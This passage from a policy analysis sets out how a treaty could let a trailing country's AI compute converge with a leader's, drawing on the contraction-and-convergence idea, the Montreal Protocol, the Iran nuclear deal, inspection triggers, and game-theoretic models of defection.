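L would probably lose less time than these two figures imply, because T starts stronger than Gan's main follower. In the model, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. T has a quarter of L's compute, so it would do research at half L's pace if both used the same share of their chips for it. Gan's cases on either side of half pace have catch-up times of 7.6 and 6.0 months, which suggest that parity would cut L's window by roughly a third. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of months.

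Another reason to prefer a low common level is that, in the model, a follower with more compute can close the same capability gap faster. In Gan's main case, compute doubles every six months, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 over a two-year pause. By the square-root rule, T would do research twice as fast with 80 units as with 20, but only 1.6 times as fast with 50. A common level of 50 would therefore give L some extra time to detect a secret programme, but L would have less capacity to respond because its own research would slow to about four-fifths of its original pace.

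### Contraction and convergence

In the early 1990s the Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, proposed "contraction and convergence" for greenhouse gases. Each country would start with an entitlement equal to its current emissions, as *C&C in Garnaut Report* explains, and the entitlements would then converge on an equal amount per person while the world total shrank. Countries with high emissions per person would cut them, and those with low emissions per person could increase theirs for a while.

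*Convergence formula*, a help page for an interactive emissions model, gives the arithmetic. A country's allocation is its share of the world budget multiplied by the budget. Its share moves toward its share of the world's population each year:

next share = current share + f × (population share − current share)

In the simplest version, f is 1 divided by the number of years left until convergence.

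For two countries with a common level, the target share is one half instead of the population share. T starts with 20 percent, 30 points short of the target. With four years left, its share moves a quarter of the way, to 27.5 percent. The next year it moves a third of the remaining distance, to 35 percent, then half, to 42.5 percent, and finally all of it, to 50 percent. The table applies these shares to a total that stays at 100 units and to one that falls by 5 units a year.

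| Year | T's share | L, total of 100 | T, total of 100 | L, total falling to 80 | T, total falling to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 27.5% | 72.5 | 27.5 | 68.9 | 26.1 |
| 2 | 35% | 65 | 35 | 58.5 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 42.5% | 57.5 | 42.5 | 48.9 | 36.1 |
| 4 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

With a total of 100, L's lead shrinks by 15 units a year, the same as when L holds at 80 and T takes equal steps. T has to build only half as much, because L's cuts close the other half of the gap.

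Yearly ceilings that add up to 100 don't guarantee that the world's stock stays at or below 100 during the year. If T installs its 7.5 units in January and L disconnects its 7.5 in December, the total will be 107.5 for most of the year. L therefore has to disconnect first, and inspectors have to confirm the cut before T builds. L will then be down 7.5 units while it waits for T to use its allowance. Smaller batches limit how far L's cuts get ahead of T's additions. If L disconnects 1.5 units at a time, five times a year, and T fills each gap before the next cut, the total stays between 98.5 and 100.

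L's old chips could also supply T's growth. At a common level of 50, L gives up 30 units and T needs 30, so T could reach parity without any increase in the world's stock of chips. T would pay more for electricity, since older chips do less work per watt, and the United States would have to permit exports it now restricts. At a common level of 60, L's retired chips would cover only 20 of the 40 units T needs.

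The formula works badly for a hold at 80 units. Suppose the total rises evenly from 100 units to 160 over the four years. By the end of the second year, L's share falls to 65 percent, but the total has reached 130 units, so L's ceiling would be 84.5 units and L could expand. It is simpler to fix L's ceiling at 80 and calculate only T's.

*Convergence formula* also offers an exponential version, in which shares change slowly at first and quickly near the end. This spares high emitters a sudden change of direction in the first year but requires steeper cuts later. It would suit a four-year schedule poorly because, at the default setting, T's share would be only about 28 percent after four steps and would then jump to 50 percent in the next.

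China has about four times as many people as the United States, so an equal limit per person would give it roughly 80 percent of the two countries' total compute and reverse their starting positions. A population rule would also reward population growth, which is why the emissions model lets users freeze the population figures in a chosen year. An equal limit for each country avoids that problem, but Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why a country with so many more people should get the same limit.

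In another version of the proposal, the economist Ross Garnaut suggested in 2008 that the entitlements of fast-growing developing countries rise at half the rate of their economies for a transitional period, if that was faster than the simple formula allowed. Rich countries would cut faster to compensate. This made Australia's budget about 20 percent smaller, according to the Climate Change Authority's *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014). L would face the same trade under a fixed total, because L must give up early every extra unit that T receives early.

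*Common but differentiated convergence (CDC)* (Höhne, den Elzen and Weiss, 2006) proposed leaving a developing country without a binding reduction path until its emissions per person reached a threshold relative to the world average. It would then have as long to converge as the rich countries had. The equivalent for compute would leave T without a ceiling until it owned, say, half as much compute as L. T would not have to negotiate ceilings it could not reach anyway, but L would lose the early warning that interim ceilings provide.

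Hohne and colleagues also wanted to avoid giving the poorest countries entitlements larger than their emissions. Under a trading system, a country can sell such a surplus, and the buyer can then emit more. A compute treaty should rule out such sales. If T could sell 20 units of unused headroom to L, L could grow to 100 units when it was supposed to stay at 80.

Governments have never adopted contraction and convergence as the basis of a climate treaty. India promoted it, and advisory bodies in Germany and Britain discussed it favourably. At the Kyoto talks in December 1997, the spokesman for the African countries supported an Indian amendment on entitlements (quoted in Meyer 2008, *Cambridge Programme for Industry*). But the Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for industrial countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own contribution.

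The Climate Change Authority, which advises the Australian government, used Garnaut's version of the idea to calculate a national emissions budget of 10.1 billion tonnes for 2013 to 2050 and to recommend that Australia cut its emissions by 40 to 60 percent between 2000 and 2030. The formula can therefore produce usable numbers once a government accepts its principle, but efforts to get the countries with the most to give up to accept it failed. Two countries may find it easier to agree than nearly two hundred, but L would still have to accept a smaller share of the total.

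### The Montreal Protocol's delayed schedule

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let developing countries with low consumption increase it while industrial countries cut theirs. Developing countries used little of these chemicals per person, and many expected to need more for refrigerators and air conditioners. The original text, in UNEP's *Article 5*, let a developing country delay the controls by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. During the delay, it could increase its consumption up to that amount. A country with a billion people could therefore consume up to 300,000 tonnes a year.

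The parties later tightened the treaty from partial cuts to a complete phase-out. These are the resulting dates for the main CFCs:

| Step | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | average of 1995–1997 |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| First major cut | 75% in 1994 | 50% in 2005 |
| Second major cut | – | 85% in 2007 |
| Phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

When governments signed the protocol, the developing countries' baseline years were about a decade away, so a country could raise its later allowance by consuming more in the meantime. The treaty limited this incentive by setting the baseline at a country's average consumption for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A compute treaty that based T's later ceilings on its stock in a future year would need a similar upper limit, or T would rush to build before the count.

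Industrial countries' factories could supply some of the growth. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* allowed production up to 10 percent above the 1986 level if the increase met developing countries' basic needs or let the parties rationalise their industries. The exporting countries could not use the extra production to raise their own consumption. A compute schedule could also distinguish between what a country produces and what it keeps. L would stay at 80 units while its chip companies made additional processors for T, and inspectors would check that those processors left L.

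The protocol's later schedules were more elaborate. A 2016 amendment covers HFCs, which replaced many of the older chemicals but warm the climate. UNEP's *Article 5*, as amended, divides developing countries into two groups. The first freezes its use in 2024 and cuts it to 20 percent of its baseline by 2045. The second starts four years later and cuts its use to 15 percent by 2047. Each country's baseline is its average use over three years plus 65 percent of an earlier baseline for HCFCs, the chemicals that HFCs replace. The addition sets the baseline above what the country actually used. T's first ceiling could likewise be its measured stock plus a fixed allowance.

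The CFC schedule largely worked. Gan, comparing the protocol with agreements on AI, notes that it phased out ozone-depleting chemicals with nearly every country taking part. This is good evidence that a treaty can set different dates for different countries and let some grow while others cut.

The Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence for growth to a permanent common level. Every country eventually had to phase out CFCs, so developing countries could delay their cuts but not keep any increase. Industry could also replace CFCs with other chemicals, and the original treaty committed the parties to help developing countries obtain safer substitutes. A country that accepts less compute has no comparable substitute to buy. One country's CFC use also posed no particular military threat to another, so industrial countries had less reason to fear the growth they permitted than L would have.

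### When the trailing power builds too slowly

The Montreal Protocol also provides for countries that cannot get what the schedule allows them. If a developing country cannot get enough of a chemical before its controls begin, it can notify the protocol's secretariat, and the parties must consider the matter at their next meeting. China could similarly be unable to import as many chips as its schedule allows. Russia had a related problem under START II because it could not afford to build up to the treaty's limit.

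The common level determines how far T falls short. Suppose T's stock grows by only 20 percent a year, roughly what McGuire's median case for Huawei implies. After four years it owns about 41 units. With a common level of 80, T has just over half its allowance, and L has almost twice as much compute. With a common level of 50, T is 9 units short and has 83 percent of L's stock. Slow growth therefore leaves T much closer to L when the common level is low, because L's cuts close part of the gap.

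Those cuts would then be based on what T was allowed to build, not what it actually built. L would have given up 30 units while T added about 21, and the world total would have fallen to about 91. That fall is welcome if the aim is to limit AI development. But if L agreed to cut only to make room for T, it could ask that each new cut depend on T using the room made by the previous one. The total would then stay close to 100, and after four years L would have about 59 units against T's 41. L would keep more compute in the meantime, but under either rule the two sides would draw level after about five years, when T reaches 50 units.

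The parties could shorten the wait by increasing T's supply. L could license more chip exports or sell its retired hardware to T. Some obligations under the Montreal Protocol depend on this kind of help. Under the amended Article 5, a developing country can report that it cannot comply because the promised finance or technology has not arrived. The other parties then may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do. A compute treaty could include a similar clause in case T falls behind because L refused export licences.

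L could also compensate T without raising T's stock. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical agreement in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and is subject to most of the restrictions. In return for accepting this arrangement, China might get access to the previous generation of American AI models or a direct share of the economic gains. T could receive similar benefits for every year that its stock stayed well below its ceiling. These would give T some of the economic value of the missing compute, but L could withdraw them at any time, whereas T would keep chips it owned.

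## Deciding what starts each phase

The treaty needs a rule for when each yearly ceiling takes effect. It can set a date, name an event that inspectors must confirm, or name both and start the phase at whichever comes first.

| Trigger | Who can delay it | Who can fake it | If nobody certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | nobody, unless both sides amend the treaty | nobody | the phase starts anyway |
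| Verified event | the side that must act, the side that must admit inspectors, and the inspectors | the side that must act | the phase does not start |
| Whichever comes first | the same parties, but only until the date | the side that must act, but only to start the phase early | the phase starts on the date |

If phases start on fixed dates, as with START I's interim ceilings, each one begins whether or not anyone has complied. For example, T's ceiling would still rise on schedule even if T had hidden 10 units.

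If a phase starts only after a verified event, whoever controls the evidence can influence when it starts. L can hold T back by admitting inspectors slowly. It could also fake a drawdown by disconnecting chips for an inspection and reconnecting them afterwards, or by retiring chips that had already failed.

Adding a date to an event-based trigger limits how long anyone can stall. The date must leave honest inspectors enough time to finish, or the event will hardly matter.

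### The phases of the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers used all three triggers. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, checked its compliance. *Annex V*, the deal's implementation plan, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the triggers.

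| Phase | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day | 90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed the deal, or earlier by consent | 18 October 2015 |
| Implementation Day | IAEA confirms that Iran has taken the agreed steps | 16 January 2016 |
| Transition Day | eight years after Adoption Day, or an earlier IAEA finding | 18 October 2023 |
| Termination Day | ten years after Adoption Day, unless UN sanctions have returned | sanctions returned in September 2025 |

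Governments used the time before Implementation Day to prepare. According to the Council of the EU's *Sanctions targeting Iran's nuclear proliferation activities*, the EU adopted its legal acts on Adoption Day but delayed their effect until the IAEA had verified Iran's steps. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* likewise ended earlier UN sanctions once the Council received the IAEA's report, without another vote. Amano (2016), the agency's head, confirmed in *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Implementation Day fell on the day of his report.

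Iran could have delayed this phase by working slowly, but that would also have delayed its own sanctions relief. In a compute schedule, however, L may gain from being slow, because it has to hold or cut its stock while T gets the next growth step.

Transition Day could come early if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA did not reach that conclusion in time to bring the day forward. *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*, from The Iran Primer, reports that the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began breaching it in 2019. In July 2022 the IAEA's head said the programme was "galloping ahead" and inspectors had "very limited visibility".

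UN restrictions on Iran's missile activities and an asset freeze applied only until 18 October 2023, so they ended without a further decision (United Nations, 2023). The EU's remaining sanctions relief required the EU to end its own measures, and its member governments decided the day before the deadline to keep them. T would therefore want its future ceilings written into the treaty, because a promise that L will approve them later would be worth less.

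The deal also scheduled some growth. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two newer types, but without rotors until after the tenth year. Like the separate dates set in 1930 for laying down and completing cruisers, this meant the other parties would see production begin two years before Iran had working machines of these types.

The powers agreed to supply enriched uranium for one research reactor if Iran could not sign a contract with a commercial supplier. They would send it in batches of about 5 kilograms, each only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had turned the last one into fuel or reactor targets. L could release chip exports to T in the same way, sending each shipment only after inspectors had found the previous one installed at a declared site.

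### Finke's four tests

Finke considers a related question: what should allow governments to relax a limit on AI? He proposes four tests for a condition:

- **Accuracy:** the condition reflects whether the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it without reducing them.
- **Verifiability:** the parties can tell unambiguously whether someone has met it, using evidence they all trust.
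- **Preservation of sovereignty:** governments keep a plausible way out if their view of AI changes.
- **Precedent:** earlier agreements have used something similar successfully.

These are his grades for the main options:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | low | high | medium | high |
| Progress in preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
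| No AI-related incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| A global AI development project | medium | high | low | low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |

Preparedness means progress in AI safety research and in society's ability to cope with powerful AI. Finke suggests a council of experts could judge it, but governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter most.

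He also considers how people could game these conditions. Companies that expected a limit to expire could use the preceding months to prepare a burst of development. If the condition were an absence of incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that the signatories are the NATO countries and China, and that they limit the compute used to train a model. It assumes they regard the danger as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect large economic benefits from AI. It also assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that no signatory can shut down another's AI development, so the main penalty for a violation is a damaged reputation.

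Under these assumptions, he recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

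The tests give somewhat different results for a compute schedule, because its triggers concern compliance rather than AI safety. A fixed date still scores low on accuracy and high on verifiability. A confirmed hold or drawdown is an accurate trigger, and inspectors can count chips more easily than experts can agree that AI is safe. This kind of trigger also has a precedent in the Iran deal's Implementation Day, though the Security Council declared that the deal's provisions should not set precedents for other countries.

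Verifiability should probably rank higher here than Finke ranks it. A dispute over the evidence delays relaxation for everyone in his agreement, but in a convergence schedule it helps one rival and hurts the other, so both have a reason to interpret unclear evidence in their own favour.

### Securing the largest clusters first

Scher and colleagues propose a timetable for bringing existing chips under monitoring, starting with the largest clusters. The last column shows how long a cluster at the lower end of each group would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit their draft treaty sets for a training run.

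| Deadline | Clusters above (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | 16 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in its group could reach the limit. Larger clusters could reach it sooner. One with 5,000 H100-equivalents would do so in just over two days, well before Day 10.

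The biggest data centres could keep running where they are, with inspectors on site to stop anyone from removing chips. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them to secure facilities, though they could still use their chips remotely. The timetable assumes that governments locate the major sites before the treaty takes effect.

These deadlines are fixed dates, and the draft is inconsistent about the last one. Its article on consolidation gives countries 120 days to consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, while the timetable appendix allows two years. Another appendix describes six political stages, from joint declarations to the safe development of superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues call hypothetical. It sets no test for moving from one stage to the next.

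A stock cap could use the same order for a different reason. A few large facilities contain most of the chips, so inspectors could confirm most of each baseline in the first months and keep looking for small clusters afterwards. If T had to wait for inspectors to find every cluster above 16, it could lose two years of a four-year schedule.

### A sample sequence

The following sequence is an illustration with a common level of 60 units. The months count from the treaty's entry into force.

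| Target month | What happens | L's ceiling | T's ceiling | L's lead at the ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The treaty takes effect | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 6 | Inspectors confirm both baselines | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 12 | Inspectors confirm L's hold, and T may take its first step | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 21 | L finishes disconnecting 10 units | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 24 | Inspectors confirm the cut, and T may take its second step | 70 | 40 | 30 |
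| 33 | L finishes disconnecting another 10 units | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 36 | Inspectors confirm the cut, and T may take its third step | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 48 | Inspectors confirm both stocks, and T may take its last step | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Before each step, inspectors must also confirm that T is at or below its current ceiling. T's first step depends only on a hold, so L does not have to give up working chips until both governments have seen the inspections operate for a year. T goes without growth for that year, but it could build data centre halls and order chips, provided that no chips arrive before the step. L could prepare export licences that take effect when the inspectors report, as the EU prepared its sanctions relief.

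L's cuts need a rule about when a chip stops counting. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, even a broken or retired chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. A schedule could adopt this rule and also remove a chip from L's total once its delivery to T is confirmed. T's step need not wait for L's chips to be destroyed if they are disconnected and inspectors have sealed them. The Iran deal similarly gave Iran an extra year after Implementation Day to finish some work at its Fordow site.

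The combined total reaches 110 units after the first step, returns to 100 after L's first cut, and ends at 120. The schedule therefore allows a modest increase in world compute so that T can build up before L cuts anything.

### When an inspection stalls

Suppose a government refuses to let inspectors into a data centre in month 11. If the phase starts on a fixed date, T gets its first step in month 12 no matter who refused. If the phase can start only after a verified event, T has to wait even when the data centre is in L, because the inspectors cannot confirm L's hold. L can then keep its full lead of 60 units by refusing access to one data centre.

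A deadline for access limits this kind of delay. Under the Iran deal, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a request to visit an undeclared site. A commission of the deal's parties then had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran had three more to carry it out. These 24 days began only after the IAEA had asked Iran for an explanation and found the answer inadequate, and that stage had no time limit. The Algemeiner's *Report: Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* described how that stage and further dispute procedures could prolong the wait.

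A compute treaty's deadline should run from the inspectors' first written question. It would also need to be shorter, because workers can remove racks of chips in days and inspectors could learn little from an empty hall. Scher and colleagues would require access within 24 hours and let officials search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But they require American and Chinese agreement for each such inspection, so either government could veto an inspection of itself. A yearly quota of inspections that need no agreement would fix this. Their draft already has a limit of 20 a year in each country, which would protect governments from constant searches.

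If the deadline passes without access, the treaty could count the site as full. If the site's power supply could run 100,000 H100s, inspectors would add one unit to the host's total, or more if the host could own more efficient chips. START I similarly counted an empty silo as holding a missile.

If T were the host, it could still take its first step but would have room for only 9 more units instead of 10. If L were the host, T's step would go ahead in full, and L would have to open the site or retire an equivalent amount elsewhere. The refusing side would bear the consequences, and one closed site would not stop the whole schedule. This rule does not help with sites that inspectors have never found.

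### When the leader delays its drawdown

Suppose L allows every inspection but never makes its first cut. The table shows the position just after month 36 under three rules for releasing T's steps.

| Rule for T's steps | L's stock | T's ceiling | L's lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule, if L complies | 60 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Only after L's verified cut | 80 | 30 | 50 | 110 |
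| Verified cut or six months after the target, whichever comes first | 80 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| On the target date | 80 | 50 | 30 | 130 |

The rule that waits for a verified cut rewards L for its delay, because T would be held back while L was still breaking its ceiling. Fixed dates protect T best, but they let world compute rise to 130 units. The combined rule falls between the two and gives L some time to solve genuine problems, such as moving customers out of a data centre before it closes.

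None of these rules forces L to cut its compute. T's ceiling could rise by one unit for every unit that L failed to remove. This would restore the planned lead of 10 units if T could build that fast, but it would also raise the total to 150, which defeats the purpose if the parties want to limit world compute.

The backup dates should count from the treaty's entry into force, not from the previous step. Suppose L delays each of T's four steps by the full six months. If the dates count from entry into force, T gets its last step in month 54. If each delay pushes back all the later dates, T gets it in month 72. An agreement with Finke's five-year term would expire before then, in month 60, leaving T at 50 units.

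T should benefit from a backup date only when L or the inspectors caused the delay. Otherwise T could hide chips, refuse a count and wait for its next ceiling. L's cuts should have fixed deadlines, because L has no reason to hurry towards an event that helps its rival.

### Automatic release or joint decision

A treaty could instead require both governments to approve every step. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement in which a council, initially made up of the United States and China, decides by consensus. Without consensus, nothing changes. Each government can also veto decisions by the treaty's technical body.

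This default suits a treaty that bans dangerous training runs, because a deadlock leaves the ban in place. But in a convergence schedule, a deadlock would leave L ahead. L could use its veto to turn a pause in T's growth into a permanent limit, or demand concessions on trade or Taiwan before approving the next step.

The Iran deal shows how much an outcome can depend on which side needs to win a vote. Under EEAS's *Annex IV*, five of the eight members of the deal's commission could settle a dispute over access, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. A proposed nuclear sale to Iran counted as approved if no member objected within 30 working days, but a single objection could block it. A sale the commission recommended went ahead unless the Security Council rejected it within five working days.

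The rule for UN sanctions on Iran worked the other way. Once a party formally complained of a serious violation, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. In September 2025 the motion to continue it needed nine votes to pass and received four, with nine against and two abstentions, according to *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025). Russia and China voted for the motion but could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions, because they returned by default.

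A vote cannot settle a disagreement between two governments, so a bilateral treaty has to rely on defaults or a third party. The simplest automatic rule is that an inspectors' report releases T's next step unless both governments object, so L could not block it alone. Automatic release worked on Implementation Day, but the IAEA was an established agency with experience in Iran. A new compute inspectorate would have no such record, and L would worry about mistaken reports.

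As a compromise, L could postpone each step once, for 30 days, if it presents specific evidence of a violation. Inspectors would use that time to check the claim, and the step would go ahead unless they confirmed it. The parties could also split each 10-unit step into five batches of 2, so that T could add only 2 units because of a mistaken report before the next check.

Automatic release also fails if nobody is authorized to sign the report. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council appoints the technical body's director by consensus, so either government could keep the post empty. A treaty should keep the outgoing director in office until both sides agree on a successor, or name a deputy who can sign in the meantime.

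## Testing whether both governments would sign and keep complying

Rules for starting each phase matter only if both governments sign the treaty and still want to comply when the next phase comes. L has to give up its lead, and T has to accept a limit on an industry it considers vital. Each also has to expect, at every later date, to gain more by complying than by breaking the agreement.

### Terms that suit one side

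The main obstacle to signing is that Washington may not accept the terms that would attract Beijing, even if both governments fear uncontrolled AI. Friedman argues that China would want access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a position near the technological frontier, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as "technologically enforced containment".

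This objection applies especially to a convergence schedule, because its purpose is parity. T would see a permanent ratio of four to one as containment, while many people in L would see T's climb from 20 units to 80 as surrender. The parties could agree on a final ratio in between, such as three to two, but it might satisfy neither.

Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker industry under their own control to a stronger one under foreign inspection. Power is divided on the American side, where private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The Senate never approved even the extension of the START II deadline, and a hold on compute would probably meet more resistance from the companies that had to pay for it.

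### Whether limits help the country that is behind

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a harsher version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by an American defence think tank. They argue that China wants limits on AI because it is behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They also expect China to cheat, whereas American courts would make American companies comply. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, likewise warns that other countries could catch up with or overtake the United States if it limited its own companies.

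These arguments are strongest against a pause that binds only the leader. A convergence schedule also binds T, which addresses the fear that T will overtake L. But L still loses its lead, which is what many American critics want to prevent.

R Street supports its warning with two treaties. Japan left the naval treaty system and built without limits, while the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The naval example is weaker, because Japan gave two years' notice and its rivals could anticipate the buildup. The Soviet example is a good reason not to sign a compute cap without inspections, which the convention lacked. R Street also says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, but its argument is about counting a model's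 parameters. Inspectors can count chips much more easily, even if they would miss some.

### The compute lead as leverage

Some American companies want to keep the lead for its own sake. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. A schedule that licensed chip exports to China would deliberately give away this advantage.

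The lead is also useful in negotiations. China has more reason to accept limits if the alternative is a race it expects to lose, and it would no longer have that reason if it reached parity before the talks. This is an argument against lifting export controls in advance, but not against lifting them gradually in return for verified limits. Even then, each step gives away some of the leverage that persuaded T to sign, and L has none left at parity.

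One reply is that the United States already has plenty of leverage, and that the obstacle to a deal is a lack of trust, which chip controls have made worse. If so, easing some of the controls could make a deal more likely. Starting with a small step would test this at little risk to L, which would still be far ahead if T took the chips and refused further inspections.

The American lead may not last anyway. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and conclude that the United States should tighten its controls. An American government could also decide to trade the lead for something while the lead is still valuable, as Britain did with its battleships in 1922.

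A Chinese government that expected to catch up might see no need for a deal. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a critic put China about eight months behind in the quality of its models but ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and older types of chips. The critic argued that such a confident country was unlikely to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. One of the scenario's authors agreed that a narrower gap would weaken China's motive to sign, but thought it would strengthen America's.

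If that is right, any change in the lead makes one government want a deal more and the other want it less. Both could still want one if each was pessimistic about its own prospects, or if both feared the race more than coming second.

### How dangerous a race has to be

The payoffs in Gan's model of an AI agreement can show how much danger would make parity acceptable to the leader. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, in arbitrary units, and a catastrophe destroys both. Development costs 0.8 during a race, and a pause costs 0.2. A country that expects to end up with a share s of strategic control therefore gets:

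(1 − chance of catastrophe) × (1 + 4s) − cost

Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both countries comply and 40 percent if both race, and assumes each gets half of the control in either case. Suppose instead that L would win 80 percent of the control in a race, matching its share of compute, but only half under a treaty that leads to parity. The treaty is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to L. The table uses different values for the chance of catastrophe in a race.

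| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Value of racing to L | Value of parity to L | Smallest share of control L would accept in a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.98 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 20% | 2.56 | 2.5 | 52% |
| 30% | 2.14 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 40% | 1.72 | 2.5 | 28% |

L prefers parity if it estimates the danger of a race at more than about 21 percent. Below that, it would accept only partial convergence. An eroding lead also makes L more willing to accept parity. Even if a race were no more dangerous than the treaty, L would accept parity if it expected racing to give it less than two thirds of the control, because the treaty also saves most of the cost of development.

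The American government probably does not see the danger this way. Concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely and saw more of an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. At the White House, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). About a week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies.

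Friedman would start smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that each side can reverse, and notice periods for withdrawal. A convergence schedule could begin with a joint count and one small step for T, and leave the common level to later negotiations. That would be easier to sign, but T would have no promise of parity.

### Why a declining leader might break the deal

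A treaty that both governments sign willingly can still fail when power starts to shift. Unlike Friedman, who thinks acceptable terms may not exist, Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that some division always leaves both sides better off than fighting, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. But a country that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep to that division later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

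For AI, suppose that "fighting" means abandoning the treaty and racing, that L has an 80 percent chance of winning a race now, and that the race would destroy 20 percent of the value at stake. L can then expect 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent of the total, from racing.

If the next step of the schedule would raise T's chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent, L would break the deal before T takes that step. After the step, T could get 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, by racing and would accept no less, so L could keep at most 60 percent. L can get 64 percent by racing now. If the step raised T's chance to only 40 percent, T could insist on 32 percent and L could keep up to 68 percent, so L would have no reason to leave.

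In general, let d be the share that a race destroys and Δ the increase in T's chance of winning. If both governments care nearly as much about the future as about the present, L breaks the deal when:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

The more destructive a race would be, the more power L will give up to keep the agreement. The largest step L will tolerate is 11 percentage points when d is 0.1, 25 when d is 0.2, and 43 when d is 0.3.

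If T's chance of winning equals its share of compute, the four equal steps to 80 units shift power as follows.

| Year | T's ceiling | T's share of compute | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20.0% | – |
| 1 | 35 | 30.4% | 10.4 |
| 2 | 50 | 38.5% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 65 | 44.8% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 80 | 50.0% | 5.2 |

Every step is well below 25 points, but the total shift is 30, and L can see the whole schedule in advance. The steps help only by delaying the loss, so the result depends on how much L values the years before parity. If L discounts the future by 5 percent a year, T's eventual claim to 40 percent of the total is worth about 33 percent today, because it begins in four years. L can keep up to 67 percent, more than the 64 percent it would get from racing. At a discount rate of 2 percent, T's claim is worth 37 percent and L can keep only 63, so L would leave at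 once unless the schedule were extended to about six years.

Even these figures are too favourable to the deal, because they assume that T gives L every benefit it can spare in the meantime. T could offer trade concessions or a share of its AI revenue, but it is unlikely to give up everything it can spare.

Powell also considers concessions that produce a sudden jump in power, such as giving up a mountain pass. The equivalent for compute might be the amount a country needs to automate most of its AI research. If that amount were 60 units, going from 58 to 62 could change T's chances more than the previous 20 units did. Smaller steps would not help with such a jump, but setting the common level below 60 would.

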